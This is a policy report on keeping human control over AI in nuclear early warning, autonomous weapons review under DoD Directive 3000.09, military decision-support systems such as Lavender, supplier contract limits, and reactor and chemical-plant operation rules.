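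A government could replace Petrov with software without breaking the promise that Biden and Xi made, because he never took part in a decision to use nuclear weapons. Under the 2022 promises, a human would have to stay in his post, since his report was plainly critical to informing such a decision. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported that the attack was real. They might also have doubted it, but they would have had less time to think, and the report would have come from a trained officer.

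A person in that post needs a way to check a warning with the stations that supply the data, as an American false alarm four years earlier shows. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into a working warning computer, which then displayed a large Soviet attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, because a realistic tape supplies the same data as a real attack. Officers discovered the error within minutes by checking with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles.

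That argument slightly understates what AI could do. A system with its own connection to the stations might have noticed the mismatch, while an officer without one might have missed it. The officers had a source of information that the faulty computer did not control, and a rule that reserves warning assessment for people has to guarantee them such a source. But developers would have to train an AI system on simulations, because nobody has real data on nuclear attacks. The Arms Control Association warns that the system could learn patterns that exist only in the simulations and mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear one.

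Officers also need to be able to reject a warning without ruining their careers. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) point out in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that people who override a system can expect personal blame if they are wrong, whereas those who follow its advice can blame the machine. In a warning centre, this pushes officers towards reporting an attack.

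The Arms Control Association proposes a "firebreak" between the computers that detect an attack and those that authorise the use of nuclear weapons. A person would have to carry the result from one to the other, so a software error in the detection system could not by itself lead to a launch order. This is easy to inspect, because an engineer can confirm that no connection exists. It does not ensure good judgement, since an officer could copy the result across without checking it. It works best if the officer must first compare the warning with data from the sensor stations.

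### Half an hour from launch to impact

A missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to reach its target, as Amoroso and colleagues note. A country that plans to launch its own missiles before the attack destroys them must do everything within that time. The figures below are rounded and illustrative, and assume a flight of exactly 30 minutes.

| Stage | Minutes needed | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|
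| Satellites detect the launch and a crew assesses it | 3 | 27 |
| Ground radar picks up the missiles and confirms the attack | 9 | 18 |
| Officers reach the president and explain the options | 4 | 14 |
| Crews receive the order, check it and launch | 5 | 9 |
| The missiles get clear before the first warheads land | 3 | 6 |

The last two stages come after the decision, so planners have to subtract the time they take in advance. That leaves the president six minutes to decide. Ronald Reagan gave the same figure in his memoirs and complained that nobody could apply reason in so short a time. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in 15 minutes, but the stages in the table take 24. The president could not wait for radar confirmation in that case, and would have almost no time to decide even without it.

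British guidance for reactors leaves the same half hour to automatic systems, which works because shutting down a reactor is nearly always safe. The only safe automatic response to a nuclear warning is not to launch, because launching a missile is never safe.

Supporters of AI in early warning hope faster analysis will give leaders more time. Suppose it saved four minutes in the first two stages, giving the president ten minutes instead of six. Someone would still have to check the AI's conclusion, because a false alarm could start a war. A four-minute check would cancel that gain, and a longer one would leave the president less than six minutes. The saving may also be small, because radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon.

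Amoroso and colleagues give three reasons why officers cannot skip checking the AI's conclusions. A system that is accurate on average can still raise a rare false alarm, AI can make perceptual errors that no person would make, and officers often cannot find out why it reached its conclusion. The researchers have not measured how long checking takes, and some of it could be done during the analysis. But their argument means that anyone who proposes AI to save time should show that it does, by timing the whole process in exercises, including the check.

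A country can gain far more time by changing its forces. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* notes that missiles in silos create pressure to launch on warning because an attack could destroy them, whereas submarines at sea can generally survive and retaliate later. A leader who relied on submarines could wait to see whether any warheads landed. Congress has instead favored keeping land-based missiles on alert. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, section 1511 of the bill that would ban AI from the launch decision would also reinforce an existing prohibition on deploying fewer than 400 land-based intercontinental missiles or lowering their alert level.

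### A numerical limit on accidental launch

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that promises of human control create a false sense of security because nobody has shown how much they reduce the risk. They propose that governments agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, and suggest less than one in 10 million a year. They base this approach on nuclear power regulation, where the American regulator set a benchmark in 1986 of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation.

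The method resembles the layer of protection analysis used for the chlorine plant, except that the starting event might be an AI system inventing a threat. The invented figures from the chlorine example show how demanding the limit is. If a false threat appeared once in ten years, other sensors failed to correct it one time in 100 and officers missed it one time in ten, then

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 false warnings a year would reach the president.

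If the president rejected nine out of ten of those, the risk of accidental launch would be 0.00001 a year, 100 times the proposed limit. Because operators fail about one time in ten, human checks alone cannot reduce the risk to that limit, and most of the safety would have to come from fewer false warnings and more independent sensors.

One advantage of a numerical limit is that it covers warning and analysis as well as the launch decision, whichever technology a state uses. But the numbers are hard to estimate. There have been few serious false alarms, an enemy may tamper with several safeguards at once, and a president's judgement in a crisis has no known failure rate. Saltini and Pan accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, but think even this would be useful because it would show how little the promises guarantee. The calculation seems most useful inside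 a government, for comparing two designs. It is a poor replacement for a rule about people, because a state could appear to meet the limit by choosing optimistic figures.

### Maintenance, planning and targeting

Nuclear forces already use AI. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American arsenal, said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they help to analyse large streams of data. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes this remark and warns that working faster with AI may leave people less able to oversee decisions and the plans behind them.

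There is a good case for using AI in some tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* gives the examples of predicting when a missile part will fail, so that technicians can replace it just beforehand, and working out the best route for a cruise missile long before any war. The author considers a use less risky if little is at stake, industry already does something similar, people have time to review the result and can tell whether it is right, and a failure can be contained. Predictive maintenance meets most of these conditions. A technician can inspect the part, and an unnecessary replacement wastes only money, although a missed fault would be more serious.

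AI could also strengthen custody, for example by controlling who gets near a weapon. Using AI to offer a commander new options during a nuclear crisis is much harder to justify, because nobody would have time to review them or any way to know beforehand which was right.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced a bill on 2 June 2026 that would bar AI from nuclear targeting. The committee's defence bill does not include the ban, according to the Arms Control Association. Her proposal addresses a weakness in the launch clause. In a crisis, a president mostly chooses among plans that officers have prepared, so a system that selected the targets would shape the decision long before the president made it.

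The main argument against a complete ban on AI in nuclear targeting is that planners usually do this work in peacetime, with months to check it. A broad definition of "targeting" could also forbid software that calculates flight paths. Engineers can test that software in simulation, but there is no such test for choosing what to destroy or how many deaths to accept. A narrower rule could let AI calculate routes, leave the choice of targets to people, and forbid AI from generating new strike options once a crisis has begun.

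Even if AI were banned entirely from the nuclear forces, it could still trigger a nuclear war, because some satellites and command posts serve both nuclear and conventional forces. If an AI system with authority over conventional weapons attacked them, the other side could mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike. The Arms Control Association also fears that AI planning software might give too little weight to this danger, which military staff would normally look for when they vet a plan. A rule meant to prevent nuclear war should therefore also require a person to approve any conventional attack on such targets, after checking what else they are used for.

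## Conventional weapons: selecting and attacking targets

The United States has no general rule that a person must approve each attack with a conventional weapon. Its main policy, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, governs which autonomous weapons the armed forces may develop and use, and which officials must approve them first. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The department last revised it in January 2023.

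Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on. It still counts as autonomous if an operator watches it and can override it.

### How the directive sorts weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles and unguided munitions. For the weapons it covers, the first consideration is who selects the target.

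If an operator picks the target, the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no special approval. The operator may choose a single target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but a model of tank does not count as a group. An officer who fires a missile at a column of tanks on his screen is using a semi-autonomous weapon, but if he sends a drone to find and attack any tank of a certain model, he is using an autonomous one. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may still find, track and rank possible targets and time the shot, provided the operator decides which to attack.

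Some autonomous weapons are also exempt from special approval. The main exemption is for defences against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. An operator must supervise the weapon, it may select only equipment as targets, not people, and it must be defending a staffed base, a crewed vessel or vehicle, or a deployed drone. Another exemption covers weapons that act on equipment without lethal or physical force.

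The table applies these rules to five examples.

| Weapon | Who picks the target | Does it need senior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at a tank column an officer has seen | The officer | No, it is semi-autonomous |
| Supervised gun on a ship that shoots down missiles | The gun | No, the defence exemption applies |
| Supervised gun that fires at people approaching a base | The gun | Yes, because the exemption covers only materiel |
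| Drone that searches an area for any tank of one model | The drone | Yes |
| Software that lists suspected fighters for an officer to approve | Formally, the officer | No |

### What the reviewers check

Any other autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the armed forces put it into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before use.

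In the first review, the officials examine the design and plans. They verify that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement, and that the weapon will complete its attack within the time and area they intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or prompt the operator for more input. The officials also examine the risk to people and objects that are not targets, protection against tampering and hacking, the plans for testing, and a preliminary legal review.

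The second review requires evidence that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to defeat it, and have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. There must also be evidence that trained operators can understand the weapon's display and switch its functions on and off, and that someone is monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could cause failures.

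The directive sets no maximum failure rate. Officials should reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives, and the research under secretary oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Three officials with different views of what is acceptable could reach different decisions on the same test results.

A weapon that has passed review needs a new one if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. This rule matters more for AI than for older weapons, because a software update can change how a drone picks targets without altering anything an inspector can see. But someone has to decide that the change is large enough to require a new review, and the programme staff who want the update have little reason to say so.

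The deputy secretary of defence can waive both reviews "in cases of urgent military need" if one of the four officials who conduct them asks. The waiver covers only the senior approvals, so the directive's general requirements for testing, legal review and human judgement still apply, but there might be no senior official outside the programme checking that they are met. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic criticised the waiver and the lack of transparency around the process. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lawmakers have drafted a measure that would require the secretary of defence to tell the congressional defence committees about each waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration.

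Outsiders know little about how strict the reviews are. In 2023 Breaking Defense discussed a Pentagon statement implying that either no proposed weapon had yet met the conditions for a review or any that had was given a waiver. Later statements were more ambiguous. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. It is reasonable to keep a weapon's weaknesses secret, but the department could do so and still publish how many weapons it has reviewed, refused and exempted.

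### Why "appropriate" human judgement does not mean a human in the loop

The directive mainly requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, although a Defense Department official told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* in mid-2026 that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, and that the phrase never appeared in department policy. The 2023 version keeps the same approach. Its procedure for approving weapons that select their own targets would have no purpose if a person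 had to approve every target.

A commander can make the judgement earlier, for example by confirming that only enemy warships are in an area of open sea and then releasing a weapon to search it, without approving any individual target. The theories of meaningful human control set out above differ on whether that is enough, and the directive does not adopt any of them.

This wording has the advantage that it can require more judgement in a city than at sea, but it also lets the department decide afterwards that whatever level of judgement it used was appropriate. The Harvard clinic objected that neither version explains what an appropriate level is. A drafter could keep the flexibility and remove most of the vagueness by requiring the commander to record the area, the permitted targets, the expiry time and the facts that would be grounds for calling off the attack.

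### The rewrite ordered in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave it 90 days from 5 June, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so anyone who relies on the 2023 text should check whether it still applies. What will change is hard to tell from the memorandum, which calls for faster adoption and fewer barriers, but also for AI that people can monitor and correct, and for commanders to remain accountable.

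The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put more detailed duties into law. As the Arms Control Association describes its defence bill for fiscal 2027, the committee would turn the directive's review process into a statute and require that weapons:

- allow human operators to supervise them and to intervene or end an attack
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give operators adequate monitoring data
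- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of each target

The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This may be its most useful provision, because reviewers cannot estimate how often a weapon will attack the wrong target if each service does not share its accident records. Near misses are especially valuable because they are far more common than disasters.

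The supervision requirement goes further than the directive, which allows a weapon to operate unsupervised. But a weapon that "allows" supervision may not always have it. A drone with a video link would seem to comply, even though an enemy could jam the link during a mission. To close that gap, the statute would have to specify what the drone does when it loses contact.

The committee's text urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also rely heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department proposed to cut by two-thirds. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote one of the accounts of meaningful human control discussed earlier and was later responsible for updating the directive, told NOTUS he was not very worried about the rewrite, because he trusts the military to want reliable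 weapons. He did see an opportunity for Congress to legally require human decisions about the use of force. The department could not remove a statutory requirement by itself.

None of this was law in early December 2026, because the committee's bill had stalled in the Senate. The House Armed Services Committee had approved a less detailed version, which told the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when updating its directive but left it more discretion. The final act could therefore omit the supervision and record-keeping duties, or include them only as topics for the Pentagon to consider.

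The number of weapons that need a decision is likely to grow. The Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. It is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Three senior officials can examine a few weapons a year closely. If dozens of cheap drones arrive with new software every month, the officials will probably have to approve whole families of drones at once or grant more waivers.

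### What states agreed in Geneva

International talks have not produced a binding rule either. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the members failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that they instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an international instrument. The members will decide whether it will be binding only after it is drafted.

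The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block what most want. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. This count comes from an advocacy group and does not show that all 98 states would sign.

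The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks. That seems fair if the experts produce precise text, because other states could adopt the text elsewhere even if the United States and Russia refuse. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

### The proposed ban on weapons that target people

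The ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable, as its president Peter Maurer explained in an ICRC statement, and those designed or used to apply force against people. In its position paper, the ICRC (2022) also proposed regulating all other autonomous weapons. States could restrict their targets to objects that are military by nature, and limit the duration, area and scale of their use so that a person can still exercise judgement over a specific attack. Under these proposals, a drone that targets tanks could be legal even though it would kill the crews, but one that targets soldiers would be banned.

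The distinction has a practical basis as well as a moral one. A tank is easy to recognise and is a military object wherever it stands, but whether someone may lawfully attack a person depends on what that person is doing. It is illegal to attack soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, and many fighters wear no uniform. Detecting a human shape with a rifle on a sensor is therefore not enough to establish that the person is a legitimate target.

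The ICRC (2026) supports its case with earlier bans. States first restricted anti-personnel landmines and later prohibited them completely, after the mines had harmed many civilians. They banned blinding lasers and certain exploding bullets before those weapons came into wide use, and the ICRC counts such early bans among the most effective. The comparison is imperfect because inspectors can find and destroy landmines, whereas the same drone may attack vehicles or people depending on its software. Armies also gave up relatively little with blinding lasers, but they expect a great deal from autonomy. Still, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's law and policy blog on 3 December, renews the argument and calls for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

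### Missiles, jamming and speed

Defence against missiles is the clearest case for letting a machine choose targets. In an invented example, ten missiles appear 15 kilometres from a ship, flying at 300 metres a second, and will arrive in 50 seconds. If an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot, the ship can fire at only five before the rest hit. This is a weak argument against the ICRC's main proposal, though, because missiles are objects rather than people. The proposed limits could allow such a defence, much as the American exemption for materiel does.

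Jamming is a harder problem for people who want human control. Most drones depend on a continuous radio link to an operator, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) reports that most crash or drift off course when electronic warfare, terrain or distance cuts that link. An army whose drones can finish an attack alone has a large advantage over one whose drones cannot.

This advantage does not always require the drone to choose a target. When the link fails, a drone could turn back, continue towards the target its operator has already picked, or search for a new one. Only searching for a new target makes it an autonomous weapon under the American definition. Continuing towards the original target recovers much of the military value while a person still makes the selection, but it is less useful against targets that hide or that nobody has seen before launch. States that reject a ban would have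 to show that those cases justify letting a machine select people as targets.

Operators are also in short supply. According to CSIS, drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and it typically takes three to six people to hit one target with one small piloted drone. At that rate, 1,000 simultaneous strikes could require up to 6,000 people. CSIS also argues that operators cannot keep up with the data and pace of decisions in a war with so many drones. Automating flying and navigation can relieve much of the burden, but armies will still face pressure to automate target selection as long as each selection takes an operator's time.

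### Autonomous attacks in Ukraine

CSIS reports that automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine in Ukraine. These functions help a pilot, and a drone with them may still be semi-autonomous. CSIS also reports that Russia is learning from every engagement and is fielding the V2U, a drone that CSIS describes as fully autonomous. If that description is right, machines are selecting and attacking targets in this war.

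The evidence for that is weaker than for AI-assisted drones. The same CSIS paper also concludes that no one has fielded a drone with complete onboard autonomy, though Russia has come closest. It documents no specific attack in which a V2U chose its own target. Such an attack would be hard to prove, since a drone that picked its own target can leave the same wreckage as one that lost contact after its operator had picked it. The records that the Senate committee wants weapons to keep would help investigators tell the two apart, but only if the army that owned the drone preserved them and handed them over.

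Russia's progress is central to the argument that Western armies must not wait. CSIS argues that Russia is free of the ethical and regulatory limits that constrain the West, and that the United States cannot learn as fast as Russia by deliberating. It recommends experiments in training and exercises, where American forces control the conditions. These experiments would provide experience without letting a machine choose whom to kill, so they are compatible with a ban on using such weapons against people in war.

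### When software suggests and a person approves

Much of the AI in current wars gathers intelligence and proposes targets for an officer to approve, but does not fire weapons. Such a decision-support system falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon as long as a person formally selects the target, even if the decision takes only moments.

The best-known example is Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published allegations from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that it was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military replied that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that it did not use AI to identify militants, and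 that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Both sides therefore accept that the system existed and that analysts used it. They disagree about what it produced and how carefully people checked the results. The figures come from anonymous officers, and nobody outside the military has been able to compare them with military records.

If the officers' account is accurate, the check could catch very few errors. An officer who confirms only that the target is a man will notice if the system has marked a woman, but not if it has marked a male teacher with the same name as a militant. At an error rate of 10%, a list of 37,000 people would include 3,700 mistakes. Reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds per name would take one person about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks, so the army could have a human review every name while exercising very little judgement about any of them.

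NOTUS reports that the American strike on a girls' school in Minab, in the early days of the 2026 war in Iran, was a mistake, and that the school was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. It also reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the campaign. These reports do not establish that Claude or any other AI system proposed the school as a target. The error could have been in a database that people had compiled years earlier.

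An average of 1,000 attacks a day is one every 86 seconds. Readers cannot infer from this rate how long anyone spent on each target, because many officers can work at once and planners may have prepared targets months before. But more time would not have helped an officer who checked the school against the database that mislabeled it. Like the chlorine operator who sees only the agent's display, the officer needs a separate source, such as a recent photograph. A rule could require reviewers to record the date and source of the latest evidence that a building is still military, and to reject the target if that evidence is too old.

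Some people would solve the problem by changing the definition. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (July 2026) called for an update because there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS would define an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and commands other weapons, so that the directive covers more than the drone or missile that delivers the explosive. The directive would then apply to a program that directs a swarm of drones by itself, but not to Lavender as the officers described it, because CSIS keeps the condition that the system acts without further human intervention, and a 20-second approval is an intervention. For decision support, the rule has to describe the approval itself, including the minimum evidence, the source the reviewer must consult and the number of targets one person may approve in an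 hour.

### Limits set by the supplier

An AI company can also try to reserve tasks for people through the terms on which it sells its models. Anthropic did so, and in early 2026 it came into conflict with the Defense Department over those terms. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to the Arms Control Association, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. In February and March the department responded with what the association calls unprecedented coercive actions against a prominent American technology company.

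In June the president's memorandum, which names no company, made the government's side of the argument general policy. It requires the national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no commercial entity can prevent the use of an AI system that their missions depend on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, the agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

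The government has serious reasons for this. If targeting software stops working during a battle because its maker objects to the operation, the commander may lose soldiers. It is also hard to justify letting unelected company executives decide how an army fights. CSIS similarly argues that the military should own the software that coordinates its drones, so that it does not depend on a chief executive's decisions.

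But allowing "any lawful use" leaves very few tasks reserved for people. American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite the directive that regulates them. The developer may also know better than the buyer where its model fails. If a company declines to supply a model for a purpose it considers unsafe, the army can still look for another supplier or build its own system, so the company is not commanding the army.

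The main weakness of suppliers' limits is that agencies can use another model. The memorandum directs them to bring in advanced models from multiple vendors, and they can use open-weight models, which a supplier cannot switch off. A restriction in one company's contract therefore affects which model does the task but does not reserve the task for a person. Forethought proposed buying from several suppliers as one safeguard against a leader who controls all of a country's military AI, but this also makes it easier to get around a supplier that refuses. Suppliers may also be unable to detect a breach, since they can rarely see what a customer does on a classified network.

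Contracts are more useful when the buyer wants the limit. A defence ministry could buy only targeting software that has no connection to the weapon's firing controls, shows the age of its evidence and logs every approval. Inspectors could test those features before delivery, and the ministry could use the same terms with every supplier. American agencies could base such clauses on the memorandum's requirement that people be able to monitor and correct AI. A later government could still drop the clauses from the next contract, so people who want the limit to last are asking Congress for a statute.

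## Hazardous materials: reactors, chemical plants, laboratories and transport

American law has long allowed only qualified people to perform dangerous acts at nuclear reactors, and a plant's owner cannot drop this rule from the next contract. Some people now want Congress to write the same kind of rule for weapons. Chemical plants, laboratories and carriers of dangerous goods work under similar rules. Most of these rules predate AI agents, so one that stops a company from using an agent may do so by accident, without anyone having weighed the risks.

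### Who may move a reactor's controls

Section 50.54(i) of the NRC regulations bars the owner of a nuclear plant from letting anyone except a licensed operator or senior operator manipulate the controls, with a narrow exemption for supervised trainees. The regulations define controls as mechanisms that directly affect a reactor's power level or its reactivity (the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or die away), so the rule covers moving a control rod. For other equipment that can change the power indirectly, the regulations require only that an operator at the controls know about the action and consent to it.

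Section 50.54(m) requires a plant with one running reactor to have at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift, with a senior operator in the control room and a licensed person at the controls at all times. The NRC adopted these numbers after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, with large plants in mind, and they suit small, simple reactors less well. Builders of new plants can request an exemption, as described in the NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing*.

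An operator's licence certifies a particular person. Under the newest version of the rules, operators must be examined by a physician every two years and pass a test at least that often. Anyone who fails the test must stop licensed duties until they have retrained and passed. The test covers only a sample of what an operator should know. A person who does well on the sample usually knows the rest, but an AI model can answer hard questions correctly and then fail an easy one, so the same test would be weaker evidence about a model.

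### Plants that can do with fewer operators

The NRC has since written an alternative to the fixed numbers, an optional set of licensing rules called Part 53. The rules took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path* (2026). NRC staff guidance explains that an applicant proposes the minimum number of licensed operators, with their positions and qualifications. The NRC approves or rejects this staffing plan together with the plant's licence.

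Part 53 relaxes the rules further for a plant that would get through an accident without human help, which it calls a "self-reliant-mitigation facility". eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026) gives the five criteria that the design must meet:

1. The plant meets the NRC's safety criteria without relying on human action to limit the effects of an accident.
2. A risk assessment shows that this holds for the events the owner has to analyse.
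3. No function needed for safety depends on an action that the safety analysis expects a person to take.
4. The safety features keep working despite any credible human error, and nobody has to operate them by hand when equipment fails.
5. No important human action is needed as an extra layer of defence.

The requirement about human error is especially demanding because the owner has to show both that the plant can manage if operators do nothing and that operators cannot defeat the safety features by doing the wrong thing. Some designs can meet it through physics. For example, if the chain reaction weakens as the fuel heats up, no mistaken command can switch that effect off.

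Such a plant would also be a safer place to try an AI agent, but the criterion covers only human errors. An agent could make errors that no person would, such as sending hundreds of contradictory commands in a minute. The physics would still protect the plant, but software that blocks an operator's typical mistakes might not block the agent's. An owner that gave an agent access to the controls should therefore repeat the analysis for the agent.

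At these plants, "generally licensed reactor operators" replace individually licensed ones, the law firm Perkins Coie notes. The NRC approves the owner's programme for training and examining these operators. The table compares the three arrangements.

| | Section 50.54 | Part 53, plant that relies on operators | Part 53, self-reliant plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may manipulate the controls | Operators and senior operators | Operators and senior operators | Generally licensed reactor operators |
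| How many the plant needs | Numbers that the NRC sets | Numbers that the owner proposes and supports with studies of how people work | Enough to monitor every fuelled reactor continuously |
| Type of licence | Individual | Individual | General |
| Who supervises changes to the reactor core | A senior operator | A senior operator, who may hold a licence limited to fuel handling | A generally licensed reactor operator |

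Even a self-reliant plant must have someone responsible for it at all times. eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (2026) requires the design to let licensed operators start a shutdown immediately "from their location". The section does not require that location to be at the plant, so it seems to allow operators to work elsewhere. The plant must also have an engineer available to help with situations that the procedures and training do not cover.

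The same section requires direct indication of whether important safety valves are open or closed. At Three Mile Island, a control panel light showed that a relief valve had been sent the signal to close, but the valve had stuck open. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed, and the reactor lost cooling water for more than two hours. A person supervising an AI agent also needs direct readings from the equipment, because a log of the agent's commands does not show what the equipment did.

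Part 53 also reserves for human operators the decision to depart from a condition of a plant's licence in an emergency. *Facility licensee requirements* (eCFR, 2026) allows this if public safety requires it immediately and no permitted action would obviously protect people as well. A senior operator or a generally licensed reactor operator must approve the departure first. Reserving this decision is a good choice because the designers did not foresee the situation, so nobody can have tested how an AI system would handle it, and because someone has to answer for breaking the rules.

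### Whether an AI agent could run the controls

eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), or Part 53, defines an operator as "any individual licensed" to manipulate the controls, so an AI agent cannot be one. But it also defines automation as a device or system that partly or fully accomplishes a function or task, and owners may assign safety functions to automation. Part 53 bars "anyone" unlicensed from manipulating the controls, and whether this stops an agent from moving control rods depends on whether the agent counts as "anyone" or as automation, which the ban does not cover.

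The second reading, that the ban applies only to people, seems more likely. Automatic shutdown systems already insert control rods without a licensed person, so the ban cannot cover every machine. Its drafters were trying to keep out unqualified people. On this reading, any protection against an unsuitable AI agent would have to come from the NRC's review of the design, including the owner's account of which functions are assigned to people and which to machines. The rules on operators and staffing do not mention AI, so the NRC would decide plant by plant whether an agent was suitable.

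Part 53 already allows a machine to control one task that changes a reactor's power. In load following, a plant automatically adjusts its output to outside signals, such as those from the electricity grid. A licensed operator, an automated control system or a cautiously set protection system must be able to immediately refuse any demand that could endanger the plant, so a machine may both follow demands and decide when to refuse them.

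Nuclear regulators have dealt with AI mainly through advice. In September 2024 the American, British and Canadian regulators published joint principles for developing AI systems for nuclear use. They advised developers to consider how much autonomy a system has and what would happen if it failed. ONR's 2026 route map focuses on the same two factors. The principles are not binding, and they do not change what "anyone" means in the control-room rule.

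The NRC is now considering reactors that need even less attention. In April 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed Part 57, a faster licensing route for microreactors and other reactors with comparable risks. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) lists support for autonomous operations among the proposal's features. The NRC asked for comments by 15 June on questions including remote and autonomous operation, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026). The final rule could settle what a person must do for a reactor with no staff on site, and would be the natural place to specify whether an AI agent may take over monitoring it.

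In September the NRC proposed changes that would also apply to existing plants, including more flexibility in licensing control-room staff and less routine reporting and record keeping (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). Each change may be reasonable by itself, but together they could make it harder for regulators to tell whether a smaller crew is coping, since regulators learn much of that from plants' event reports.

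A letter to the NRC's chairman, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), questions whether the NRC has adequately evaluated the whole programme's cumulative effect on safety. The programme covers 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents. The letter is mainly about radiation limits and does not mention AI, but the question matters as much for staffing.

### Chemical plants and utilities

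American chemical plants have no equivalent of the reactor operator's licence. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's 1992 process safety rule covers sites with large amounts of dangerous chemicals, such as chlorine. It requires a written emergency shutdown procedure that assigns responsibility to "qualified operators". The drafters plainly had people in mind, and the rule does not mention AI.

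The rule requires employers to train the employees who operate a process, but it does not require that employees operate it, so a plant that hands work to an agent has fewer people to train. A plant that installs an agent must still follow the rule's procedure for managing changes to technology and equipment, which includes considering the effect on safety before the change. A drafter could use that step to decide which tasks the agent may not do.

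The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, representing seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in 2025. The agencies warn that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, mainly because these models can produce plausible but false answers. Developers also usually build in some randomness, so the same input can lead to different outputs, which makes a model hard to test the way engineers test a pressure switch.

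The agencies do not define "safety decision." Deciding to open the liquid valve at the chlorine plant would surely be one. It is less clear whether advising the operator who makes that decision counts, but the agencies warn that false information given to decision makers can also lead to unsafe conditions. An operator's approval is therefore not enough by itself to satisfy the agencies' advice.

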